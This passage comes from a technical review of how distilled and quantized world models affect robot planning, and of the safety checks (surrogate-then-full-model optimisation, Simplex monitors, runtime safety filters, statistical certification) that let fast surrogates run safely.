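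Redrawing the rounding error worked much less well on the DeepMind Control suite, where simulated bodies have to run, walk or balance. It removed less than half of the damage in 7 of 12 combinations. For a walking body at 3 bits, it increased the share of the score lost from 56.9% with ordinary rounding to 78.9%. A smaller share of the error persisted between rounds in these tasks, so there was less for redrawing to remove. Across 12 tasks, redrawing tended to help more when a larger share of the error persisted, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

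An engineer should probably improve the rounding itself before trying any of this. Choosing the range of values separately for each channel of the network removed most of the damage. Adding random rounding then gave a borderline extra benefit with TD-MPC2 and none overall with DINO-WM. A newer 4-bit format, which gives each block of 16 numbers its own scale, caused clear damage in only 2 of 12 tasks. Low precision may not be worth the trouble, because on the graphics card tested, the low-precision planner was 1.3 to 1.5 times faster than a 32-bit one but no faster than a 16-bit one.

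### A student's fixed errors

These experiments tested rounding, not distillation. However, a student that makes a single prediction also gives the same plan the same error in every round, so a planner may exploit it in the same way. The harm could be larger or smaller than with rounding, and only a test with the student inside the planner can show which. The remedy for rounding would not directly fix the student's errors, because a student that has learned the wrong behavior for ice will still be wrong about ice however its numbers are rounded. Alternating between several students from round to round might help, but not with mistakes they all inherited from one teacher.

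For a student that samples its futures from random noise, the table suggests trying the same noise for all candidates within a round and redrawing it each round. Giving each candidate its own noise would make the comparison unfair, and keeping the noise fixed for a whole decision could let a lucky future survive every round.

### Search errors and model errors

Exploitation is only one possible cause of a failed plan. The planner may never have tried a good plan, which is a search error, and more search could help. Or the model may have given a bad plan the best score, which is a model error.

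Jia and colleagues distinguish search errors from model errors using a plan known to work, such as the actions from a recorded demonstration. They score it with the same model and compare its predicted cost with that of every candidate recorded during the search. If the working plan has the lowest cost, the search missed it, and the failure is a search error. If any candidate scores as well or better, the failure is a model error. On PushT, 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures were search errors, while on short Meta-World tasks, all 67 failures were model errors. These Meta-World failures came from the model's predictions rather than the planner's cost, which is the distance to a goal image. That cost separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when computed on the actual outcomes, but 0.54, close to guessing, when computed on the model's predictions.

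More search had the effects this diagnosis implies. Searching four times as many plans raised DINO-WM's successes on PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Meta-World, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43.

Compression can turn one kind of error into the other. Jia and colleagues lowered the precision of two world models' predictors on PushT and changed nothing else. The table shows the share of failures on 32 tasks that were model errors, and the number of successes on 96 new tasks when the search started from demonstrations. JEPA-WM is a latent world model similar to DINO-WM.

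| Precision | DINO-WM: model errors | DINO-WM: successes | JEPA-WM: model errors | JEPA-WM: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% | 86 | 33% | 85 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 57 | 0% | 85 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 44 | 38% | 86 |
| 4 bits | 91% | 6 | 73% | 67 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1 |

A student model can therefore need less search where its teacher needs more. An engineer who knows that the teacher improves with more search might give the student more search too, which would only expose more of the student's mistakes.

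Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of World Model Quantization*, found a similar limit when they compressed DINO-WM's weights. In a task where an agent must get through a door in a wall, the best 4-bit version's success rate rose from 20% to 94% after 50 planning iterations, matching full precision. No 3-bit version got above 14%. In the harshest settings, the planner failed to reduce the distance to the goal that it was minimising, and sometimes increased it. On PushT, the predicted images often still looked plausible when success collapsed, so looking at them would not have revealed the problem.

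Their results also suggest compressing the predictor rather than the encoder. On PushT, reducing the encoder from 8 to 6 bits cut success from 66% to 14%, while doing the same to the predictor left it at 66%. This is convenient because the predictor runs thousands of times per plan, whereas the encoder processes each camera image once.

### The planner's share of the failures

A success rate depends on both the model and the planner. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) changed only the planner. DINO-WM and two similar models predict several control steps at a time, but the standard CEM planner samples a separate action for each control step. Yin and colleagues instead sampled one action per model step and held it constant throughout that step. With the same models, cost function and number of rollouts, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188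 episodes. At least 55% of the original failures, or 38% after allowing for chance, were therefore avoidable without changing the model. If a student and its teacher differ by a few failures under a poor planner, the difference may have little to do with distillation.

Yin and colleagues define a search error more broadly than Jia and colleagues do. They include any failure that another planner would avoid with the same model, even if the first planner failed by exploiting the model. One of their experiments, which ran two planners on the same world model, shows why this definition is useful. CEM executes the average of its best samples, while the other planner executes its single best sample. On 24 PushT tasks with held actions, CEM's plans had a median predicted cost of 0.075 and an actual cost of 0.081. The other planner's plans had a predicted cost of 0.132 and an actual cost of 0.535,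 and 35% of their movements lay outside the range of the training data. Approval of a surrogate should therefore specify the planner and its settings, because a small change to either can expose errors that the original test missed.

### One-step accuracy

Developers often choose between versions of a model by one-step prediction error, which they can measure without a planner. Cheung and He (2026) tested this practice in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*. They trained LeWorldModel further on PushT for five epochs, or passes through the data, with three random seeds. The first epoch cut one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the next four, the error fell by another 11%, but success stayed between 93.6% and 94.7%. Across the 15 checkpoints, the correlation between error and success was −0.010.

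One-step error can still be useful. The checkpoints differed little, and an evaluation on 50 tasks can't detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 points. The first epoch shows that a large change can matter. But a student whose one-step error is 10% higher than its teacher's could plan either better or worse than the teacher. A limited range of task difficulty doesn't explain the result. Where the block started in a region with little training data, success began at 80% and still stopped improving after the first epoch.

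How much success improves when one-step error falls also differs between tasks. In a two-room navigation task, further training cut one-step error by 93% but changed success by −0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Error in predicted reward may be a better quick check. In the rounding experiments, this error was larger with ordinary rounding than with the remedy in all 19 Meta-World combinations and in all eight tasks with the larger model. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so the check still needs testing on new tasks.

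Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, take a different approach by asking whether the model is accurate enough for the choices the planner makes. Their method, CURE, compares the planner with a rule that always takes the same action $b$:

$$\text{certificate}_b = \text{predicted gain over } b \;-\; \hat\varepsilon\,\|\hat\alpha_b - \hat\alpha_\pi\|$$

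Here $\hat\varepsilon$ is the model's error on held-out recordings. The weights $\hat\alpha_b$ and $\hat\alpha_\pi$ measure how much more often the fixed rule and the planner take each action than it appears in the recordings, so the last factor grows when the rule and the planner differ on actions that are rare in the recordings. If the predicted gain is 0.2 and that factor is 3, a teacher with an error of 0.05 scores 0.2 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.05 and passes, but a student with an error of 0.1 scores 0.2 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.1 and fails unless the engineer tolerates a loss of more than 0.1.

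In a simulated pushing task, decisions that passed fell short of the best available action by 0.06 on average, while those that failed fell short by 0.38. Visual quality did not indicate which decisions were good. Passing means only that no fixed action is likely to beat the planner by more than the chosen tolerance. Because $\hat\varepsilon$ averages over the recordings, a missed rare hazard hardly changes it.

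### A distilled planning model judged by its score

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *TD-MPC-Opt*, distilled a world model that a planner then used. They compressed a version of TD-MPC2 from 317 million parameters to 1 million. The student trained on the teacher's recorded data with an added loss,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{distill}} = \big(R_{\text{teacher}}(s,a) - R_{\text{student}}(s,a)\big)^2,$$

averaged over the data, which pulls its predicted reward $R$ for action $a$ in state $s$ towards the teacher's. On 30 simulated control tasks, the student averaged 28.12 on a scale that ends at 100. A model of the same size trained equally long without a teacher averaged 27.36. With larger batches and fewer training steps, the model without a teacher won, 26.94 to 25.44. The benefit of distillation was therefore small and depended on the training settings.

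Students trained to copy the teacher's predicted next states as well as its rewards scored at most 8.78 in short training runs, compared with 17.85 for copying rewards alone. The teacher's latent state has 1,376 numbers and the student's has only 128, so compressing one into the other lost too much information. Storing the finished student at 16 bits did not lower its score, but storing it at 8 bits reduced the score to 5.09. In the rounding experiments, 8-bit numbers did not harm a 5-million-parameter TD-MPC2, so bit width alone does not predict how well a compressed model will plan.

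The average score is not enough to judge safety because it does not measure the gap between the rewards the student predicted for its chosen plans and the rewards it received, or how often it failed dangerously. The student also performed poorly on tasks with rare rewards, precise control or long-term planning, and avoiding a rare fall several steps ahead has much in common with those tasks. The distillation loss covers only recorded states and actions, so it does not correct the student's errors on plans that a search finds outside that data.

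### Evidence that fast models can be good enough

The best argument for optimism comes from video models. In *WorldLine*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) distilled a robot video model from 35 sampling steps to four, partly by distribution matching. This cut the time to generate 129 frames from 90 seconds to 21. Both versions generated videos predicting the outcomes of recorded action sequences, and a vision-language model judged from each video whether the robot had succeeded. Its judgments were correct for 74% of the original model's videos and 73% of the distilled version's.

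The full model also helped choose actions. Two robot policies each proposed 32 action sequences, and the vision-language model picked the best using WorldLine's predicted videos. This raised task success by 19.1 and 21.4 percentage points over running the policies directly. Zheng and colleagues report that the four-step version kept most of this gain, even though neither version had trained on those tasks.

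A one-point difference in accuracy is weak reassurance, because this test barely separates good models from bad ones. A rival model, OpenDW-0.5, scored 71%, although its predicted robot overlapped much less with the real one in failed attempts (0.22, compared with 0.47 for WorldLine, where 1 is a perfect match). Distillation lowered WorldLine's overlap to 0.43 on the same measure, and from 0.27 to 0.20 on DROID recordings, which were not in WorldLine's training data. Also, if 1% of the test sequences end in a dangerous fall, a student that misses every one loses at most one point of accuracy.

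Zheng and colleagues warn that a prediction can be good enough to judge success and still rank two similar candidates in the wrong order. They found the four-step version less reliable when the choice depended on fine differences. The 32 candidates came from trained policies, so most were probably sensible. A planner that optimises thousands of sequences against the model would be much more likely to exploit its errors.

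*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports an even stronger result, a correlation of 0.989 between policy scores from a fast video model and a leaderboard of real-robot tests. Jeon and colleagues ran eight robot policies inside the video model and had a vision-language model score 4,186 rollouts. The video model uses four sampling steps and produces about 15 frames per second, but they trained it to work with few steps directly, without a teacher. The result is therefore evidence for fast models rather than for distillation.

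The result is good evidence for using such models to rank policies, but much weaker evidence for using them to plan. Each policy's score averages about 500 rollouts, so errors in opposite directions cancel, whereas a planner acts on individual predictions. A model that predicted half the true failure rate for every policy would still correlate perfectly with reality. WorldFailBench showed that a model can even get the success rates right and the failures wrong. These policies also did not choose their actions by searching the video model, so the test did not reward them for finding its weak points.

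### A test procedure

The following test can run offline in a physics simulator, with fewer trials on the real robot, so the teacher's slowness matters less.

1. **Run the teacher and the student on the same tasks.** Keep the planner, its settings, the starting states and the random seeds the same, and compare results task by task. Cheung and He found that an unchanged model's success rate can vary by up to 26 points between evaluation seeds, enough to hide a serious loss. In 200 tasks, suppose the teacher alone succeeds on 18 and the student alone on 6. The success rates differ by only 6 points, but if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would arise about 2% of the time. Count dangerous failures separately, because a student can match its teacher's success rate and fall more often.

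2. **Compare predicted with actual outcomes for the plans the planner executed.** Do the same for a sample of random plans from the first round of search. The difference between the two measures exploitation:

$$X = \big(\hat c - c\big)_{\text{executed}} - \big(\hat c - c\big)_{\text{random}},$$

where $\hat c$ is predicted cost, $c$ is actual cost and each bracket is an average. If the student predicts costs 0.02 too high for random plans and 0.30 too low for executed ones, $X$ is −0.32. Some exploitation is unavoidable, since even pure noise makes the best of many plans look too good. The useful comparison is with the teacher's $X$ at the same search effort.

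3. **Increase the search effort.** Use four times as many candidates, then twice as many rounds, and record both predicted and actual cost. If both fall, the search was too small. If the predicted cost falls while the actual cost or the number of accidents rises, the planner is exploiting the model. One of the settings should be the one the robot will use. A fast student will probably get more candidates than the teacher ever had, and Zheng and colleagues leave open whether the extra candidates make up for its ranking errors. For a student that samples its futures, increase the number of futures per plan separately, because that reduces noise but leaves any bias in place.

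4. **Find the cause of each failure.** For tasks where the teacher succeeded and the student failed, the teacher's plan can serve as the plan that works. Score it with both models, alongside the plan that failed. If the planner replans along the way, compare the two plans from the same state and check that the teacher's still works from there.

| Student gives the lower cost to | Teacher gives the lower cost to | Likely cause | What to try |
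|---|---|---|---|
| The plan that works | Either | The student's search missed it | More search or better starting candidates |
| The plan that failed | The plan that works | Distillation changed the ranking | More training on plans like these, or a larger student |
| The plan that failed | The plan that failed | The teacher has the same fault, but its own search missed the bad plan | Repair the teacher |

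The fault in the last row is easy to miss because the teacher's success rate looks fine. Planning with the teacher is slow, so the search may never have reached the bad plan. With a faster student that has the same fault, the planner will reach it sooner.

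## Running the surrogate with checks

Even a student that passes these tests may encounter a floor, load or delay that the tests didn't include. Engineers can prepare for this by checking the student's plans with a slower model, leaving a margin for its errors, correcting its safety estimates while the robot runs, or handing control to a backup. Each of these methods slows the robot or restricts what it may do, and some rely on the student's own predictions, which may be wrong.

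### Search with the surrogate, finish with the full model

A pressurised water reactor that follows demand on the electricity grid needs a plan for its control rods over the next 24 hours, and simulating each candidate plan is slow. Beja-Battais, Dupré and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization*, use a surrogate for only the first part of the search:

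1. A small transformer network learns the reactor's behaviour from 10,000 simulated days. It runs 100 to 500 times faster than the full simulator.
2. When the demand schedule or the planning objective changes, gradient descent uses the network to optimise the plan's 144 rod movements. At this stage, the safety limit on uneven power in the core is only a penalty in the cost, so a plan can break it.
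3. The result becomes the starting point for the usual optimisation with the full simulator, where the limit is a hard constraint.

The network stage took 1% or 5% of a 20-minute budget. When the demand schedule had changed, the median plan made with the 5% share and five iterations of the full simulator had a 91% lower cost than one that started from no rod movement. Starting from the previous plan lowered the cost by only 31%. However, 35% of the plans broke the safety limit after the network stage. That fell to 5% after five iterations of the full simulator and to zero after ten.

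The paper also bounds how bad the surrogate's plan can be. Suppose the surrogate's predicted trajectory is never more than $M$ from the full simulator's, and the cost changes by at most $K$ for each unit of change in the trajectory. The two models then disagree about any plan's cost by at most $KM$. The surrogate's favourite plan $\hat u$ can look $KM$ too cheap and the truly best plan $u^*$ can look $KM$ too expensive, so

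$$J(\hat u) - J(u^*) \le 2KM,$$

where $J$ is the cost under the full simulator. If $J$ is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction, the two plans must be close together:

$$\|\hat u - u^*\| \le 2\sqrt{\frac{KM}{\mu}}$$

Beja-Battais and colleagues acknowledge that real control problems are rarely strongly convex. Even the first bound fails when a robot's cost jumps. In the pond example, a tiny error in height could change the cost by 99, so no finite $K$ exists. Beja-Battais and colleagues keep the second stage because they have no guarantee for complex systems without it. This stage works like a safety filter, bringing the plan back within the original constraints.

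They also argue that a bad starting point can only slow the optimisation down. But with a deadline, slower optimisation means a worse plan. In the worst run with the 1% setting, the plan after all 20 iterations had a cost about six times that of the plan that started from nothing. The surrogate also has to be good enough to help. With starting points from two other types of small network, the median plan's cost after five iterations was about 70% higher than when starting from nothing.

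A planner that samples action sequences can use a version of this approach that takes less computation, in which the student searches and the teacher re-scores a shortlist. With TD-MPC2's three-step horizon, re-scoring ten plans takes 30 teacher predictions, compared with 9,216 for a full search. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports a small search on a maze task in which a successful plan was among the final candidates in 90.3% of episodes, but the candidate with the best score succeeded in only 56.2%. This suggests that a perfect scorer could have raised the success rate by 34 percentage points, and a real teacher by less. Because the search narrows as it goes, the shortlist may consist of near-copies of one bad plan, so it makes sense to include some candidates from earlier rounds.

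### When the check runs out of time

*Verify2Act* (2026) describes a robot arm that plans with a vision-language model and checks its plans with a world model before executing them. Checking added 24 seconds to each planning call, which took 3.4 seconds without it. With one of the world models, 38% of plans hit the replanning limit and ran unverified. Those plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for verified plans, so passing that model's check was little evidence that a plan would succeed.

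A safer rule is to keep following the last plan that passed the checks when a new one fails. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, trained a network to propose a whole action sequence, then simulated each proposal once with the full model. The controller uses the proposal only if it satisfies every constraint, ends in a region where a simple controller can keep the system safe, and does at least as well on the control objective as the rest of the previous plan. Otherwise, it continues with the previous plan and appends one action from the simple controller. If the first plan is safe and the full model is correct, the system stays safe however bad the network's proposals are.

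In simulated flights of a quadcopter near a wall, 84.8% of runs stayed within the constraints when the controller always followed the network. With the check, all runs were safe, and the controller fell back on the previous plan in about 8% of steps. One decision took 0.2 milliseconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for full optimisation. In a second test, on a chemical reactor, the controller used the previous plan in nearly half of the steps, almost always because that plan scored better on the control objective. A high fallback rate therefore does not always mean that the network's plans are unsafe.

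The method needs a full model that can simulate one plan within the control period. WestWorld's teacher was far too slow for that on the Go1, so a physics simulator would be more realistic. The guarantee also depends on the checking model matching reality.

### Error bounds and wider margins

If nothing slower fits in the time available, the planner can leave room for the student's errors. Suppose the student's predicted position is off by at most $e$ after one step from a known start. At the next step it starts from the wrong position, and the dynamics can stretch that error by a growth factor $L$ before the student adds a new one. The error $E_n$ after $n$ steps therefore satisfies $E_{n+1} \le L E_n + e$, and adding up $H$ steps gives

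$$E_H \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

With $e$ = 0.01 metres, $L$ = 1.1 and $H$ = 20, the margin is 0.57 metres. The table shows how the margin depends on the horizon.

| Steps ahead | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 m | 0.05 m | 0.06 m |
| 10 | 0.07 m | 0.10 m | 0.16 m |
| 20 | 0.09 m | 0.20 m | 0.57 m |
| 40 | 0.10 m | 0.40 m | 4.43 m |

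In a corridor with half a metre of clearance on each side, a planner with $L = 1.1$ would reject every 20-step plan. A more accurate student that cuts $e$ to a tenth extends the horizon for the same margin only from 20 steps to 42. The margin grows this fast because it is calculated for the largest possible error, in the worst direction, at every step. Real errors partly cancel, but an engineer who relies on that gives up the guarantee.

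Reducing $L$ is more promising. A simple controller that steers the robot back towards its planned path can bring $L$ below one, and the margin then levels off. At $L = 0.9$, the margin never exceeds 0.1 metres. This works only for errors the controller can correct, so it won't help once a foot has gone through the ice.

### Certifying or testing a fast controller

The same kind of margin appears in Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, but their network replaces the controller, not the simulator. It learns to give the action that MPC would choose, without any search. They first design an MPC controller that can tolerate an action error of up to $\epsilon$, then train the network to stay within that error. If the network is within $\epsilon_D$ at every training point, it is also within $\epsilon$ at any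 state whose distance from a suitable training point is at most

$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon - \epsilon_D}{L_{\text{MPC}} + L_{\text{NN}}},$$

where the two constants limit how fast the MPC controller's and the network's actions can change between nearby states. "Suitable" means that the MPC controller's action changes smoothly between the two states.

For a chemical reactor with four state variables, $\delta$ was 0.006 and covering the states took 6.4 million training points. The trained network made each decision in 0.59 milliseconds, 35 times faster than MPC. Its largest error in 16,000 decisions was below 0.001, while the design allowed 0.05. But halving $\delta$ multiplies the number of points by 16 with four state variables, and by about 137 billion with the Go1's 37. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated $L_{\text{MPC}}$ by sampling 10,000 states, so the certificate depends on that estimate.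 A long horizon also shrinks the permitted range of states. In their example of a drone moving up and down, with $L = 1.05$, the margin after 29 steps cut the range of heights by 31% and the range of speeds by 37%.

Systems that are too large to certify can still go through statistical tests. Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, needed a new motor command every millisecond, but MPC took 116 milliseconds on average. Their network took 0.24. They ran it through 35,000 simulated trajectories and passed those in which its output never differed from MPC's by 2% or more of the output range. The pass rate was 97.99%. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed share can be from the true one, gives a margin of

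$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.01)}{2 \times 35{,}000}} = 0.0087$$

at 99% confidence, so the true pass rate is at least 97.1%, just above the 97% they required.

This method suits a requirement of 97% but not a rare hazard. An engineer would need about 2.6 million trajectories to get the margin down to 0.001, whereas about 4,600 trajectories without a failure would support the claim, at the same confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The test also covers only the simulator. On the real tool, the spring angle at impact settled at about 0.16 radians instead of the target of 0.2, probably because the model did not quite match the hardware.

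Software can sometimes prove properties of a student model if it is small. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, compute a set of states in which a controller can keep a neural network's predicted system safe indefinitely, then keep MPC inside that set. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, trained a world model of camera images, built from operations that verification software can bound. On an emergency-braking task in colour, their procedure could determine, for over 80% of the state space, whether the modelled system was safe. Such proofs cover the real robot only as far as the model is faithful. If the student no longer predicts slips, a proof about it doesn't show that the robot is safe when it slips.

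### Correcting the safety estimate during operation

Each new camera image shows whether the last prediction was right. *When World Models Lie* describes a safety filter that uses this. As in UNISafe, each latent state $z$ has a learned value $V(z)$, which is negative if the robot can no longer avoid a failure. At each step the filter does the following:

1. It infers the current latent state $z_t$ from the new image and measures the distance from the predicted one, $e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|$.
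2. It uses the errors so far to set a radius $q$ that should contain about 80% of errors.
3. It predicts the next state $\hat z_{t+1}$ and searches the surrounding states for the lowest value:

$$\bar V = \min_{\|z - \hat z_{t+1}\| \,\le\, \min(q,\, q_{\max})} V(z)$$

4. If $\bar V$ is at or below a threshold, a backup policy takes over.

The cap $q_{\max}$, set from earlier recordings, stops the filter from worrying about states that make no physical sense. The radius adapts through a target miss rate $\alpha_t$, which starts at 0.2:

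$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + 0.05\,(0.2 - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the radius, and a hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. Four hits cancel one miss, so without the cap, misses settle at about one in five, even if conditions change.

In one test, a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery area as it had during training. All the networks in UNISafe's ensemble were wrong in the same way, so their disagreement stayed low until the car crashed. A method that checked whether the learned values were consistent with each other also reacted too late. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the area, and the new filter steered it away from the obstacle.

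The hardware tests covered 480 runs in which a robot arm tried to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. With delayed camera images, the new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the other filters. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the others. That is fast enough for the arm, which makes 15 decisions per second, but not for the Go1, which makes 90. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, UNISafe failed less often than the new filter but often stalled, so the new filter completed the task more often.

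The theoretical guarantee is fairly weak. With the hardware settings, it ensures that in at least 75% of runs, the error exceeds the radius on no more than 45% of steps, plus $17/T$ for a run of $T$ steps. At 15 steps per second, this allows the error to exceed the radius on up to 56% of the steps in a ten-second run. The guarantee covers only prediction errors, so it does not limit how often accidents happen.

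Correction during operation works best when prediction errors build up before any harm occurs, as with a slippery floor, a heavier load or a slow camera. Thin ice may give no such warning, because the robot's predictions can be accurate at every step until the ice breaks, and the error then rises too late to prevent harm. Correction also requires the student to represent what has changed. If its latent state contains nothing about friction, a change in friction will show up only through its effect on movement.

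### Handing over to the teacher

A threshold can also decide when the student should skip planning. *Fast-TD-MPC*, the system in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), uses a quick policy to choose the action unless a detector flags the situation as unfamiliar, in which case the full TD-MPC2 planner takes over. The detector takes about 0.2 milliseconds, the policy takes 0.4, and the planner takes about 65 times as long as the policy. At one threshold setting, the system matched the full planner's performance, which the quick policy alone did not, and cut the average time per step from 27.3 to 19.4 milliseconds on one set of tasks.

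For safety, the slowest case matters more than the average. Unfamiliar situations tend to last for many steps, and the robot needs the planner on all of them. The robot also keeps moving while it waits. A teacher that takes 138 milliseconds, as WestWorld's does, would delay the Go1 by about 12 decisions, and at 1 metre per second the robot would travel 14 centimetres in that time. According to *WorldPlanner* (2025), planning one step ahead with NVIDIA's large Cosmos model takes up to several minutes, which is too slow for it to take over while the robot is moving.

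*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) offers a way to handle the delay. When a fast detector flags a problem, a slow language model chooses how to respond. Until it answers, model predictive control allows only movements that keep several recovery options open for up to $K$ steps, where $K$ is set from measured response times. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that this system reached a recovery area in every test scenario, far more often than a planner that ignored the delay. A robot that waits for its teacher could use the same rule, with $K$ based on the teacher's slowest responses. It would need a model other than the suspect student to determine which options are still open.

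### Stopping safely

If the teacher is too slow or no better than the student, the robot can stop. Stopping is easy for a wheeled robot on a flat floor, but a two-legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore proposes learning which states allow a safe emergency stop and monitoring whether the robot is in one. The threshold has to be set so that the stop triggers while the robot is still in such a state.

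*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) arranges the fallbacks in order. The robot first tries a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance, then backs up to the last state with a safe action, then searches again with more candidates and a shorter horizon, and finally calls a human operator. The paper recommends that developers report how often the robot uses each step alongside its collision rate, since a robot can avoid collisions by constantly stopping.

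A handover can fail at several points. If the alarm catches 90% of dangerous situations and the fallback works in 95% of those, the handover still fails in 14.5% of dangerous situations. In their safety survey, Wang and colleagues recommend testing the complete chain with late alerts, faulty sensors, a disabled monitor and a missing backup controller. They also suggest versioning the model, planner, thresholds and backup as one system, so that a new student never runs with the old one's threshold.

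### An independent check

The main weakness of a handover rule is that its alarm often comes from the student itself, and distillation may have removed the signal that the alarm depends on. Even undistilled models can lack this signal. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes a driving world model that lost track of obstacles in its imagined futures. The model's ensemble disagreement detected obstacles about as well as guessing (AUROC 0.52), so the planner received no warning.

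Suppose the student and the check each miss 10% of hazards. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of hazards get past both. If the check reads the student's latent state and misses exactly the same hazards, 10% get past both and the check adds nothing. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly notes that copies of learned components tend to share faults, and recommends using a different algorithm or sensor instead. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that checks planned actions against a separately trained world model. This is better than checking them against the student itself, but two models trained on the same recordings may miss the same falls.

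Control engineers have a standard design for this, called Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it as a capable controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The planner and student would together be the capable controller. For a walking robot, the monitor could use measured body tilt, foot slip and distance to obstacles, none of which depends on the student's predictions. Such checks need little enough computation to run at every control step.

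Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that the capable controller can operate only where engineers have certified that the safe one can recover. A cautious certificate therefore keeps the robot away from places it could have handled. The researchers reduce this problem by switching between several safe controllers. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared sensor or timing fault can defeat both the check and the fallback. For example, a monitor that uses the planner's camera is not fully independent, because it fails when that camera does.

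For a robot that could hurt someone, the independent check is worth using despite this drawback, because it is the only option here that can still work when the student and teacher make the same mistake. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) likewise recommends that a world model inform the safety system but stay separate from the part that enforces the limits.

### Matching the arrangement to the task

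The times in the table are per decision. Where a failure could cause serious harm, the surrogate should run only if the whole arrangement in the last column fits in the time available.

| Time available | A failure is cheap | A failure could cause serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Search with the student and re-score a shortlist with the teacher | Start with the surrogate, then optimise with a trusted full model until the plan meets every constraint |
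| About a second | Re-score a shortlist, and keep the last accepted plan if time runs out | Check each plan with a trusted simulator, keep a safe plan ready, and add an independent monitor |
| About 50–100 milliseconds | Student with correction from observed errors | The same, plus an independent monitor and a tested way to stop |
| About 10 milliseconds | Student with short plans and fixed limits on speed and tilt | Simplex design, with the student active only where the safe controller can recover |
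| 1 millisecond or less | Network controller with statistical tests | Certified network controller if there are few state variables, otherwise a simple verified controller |
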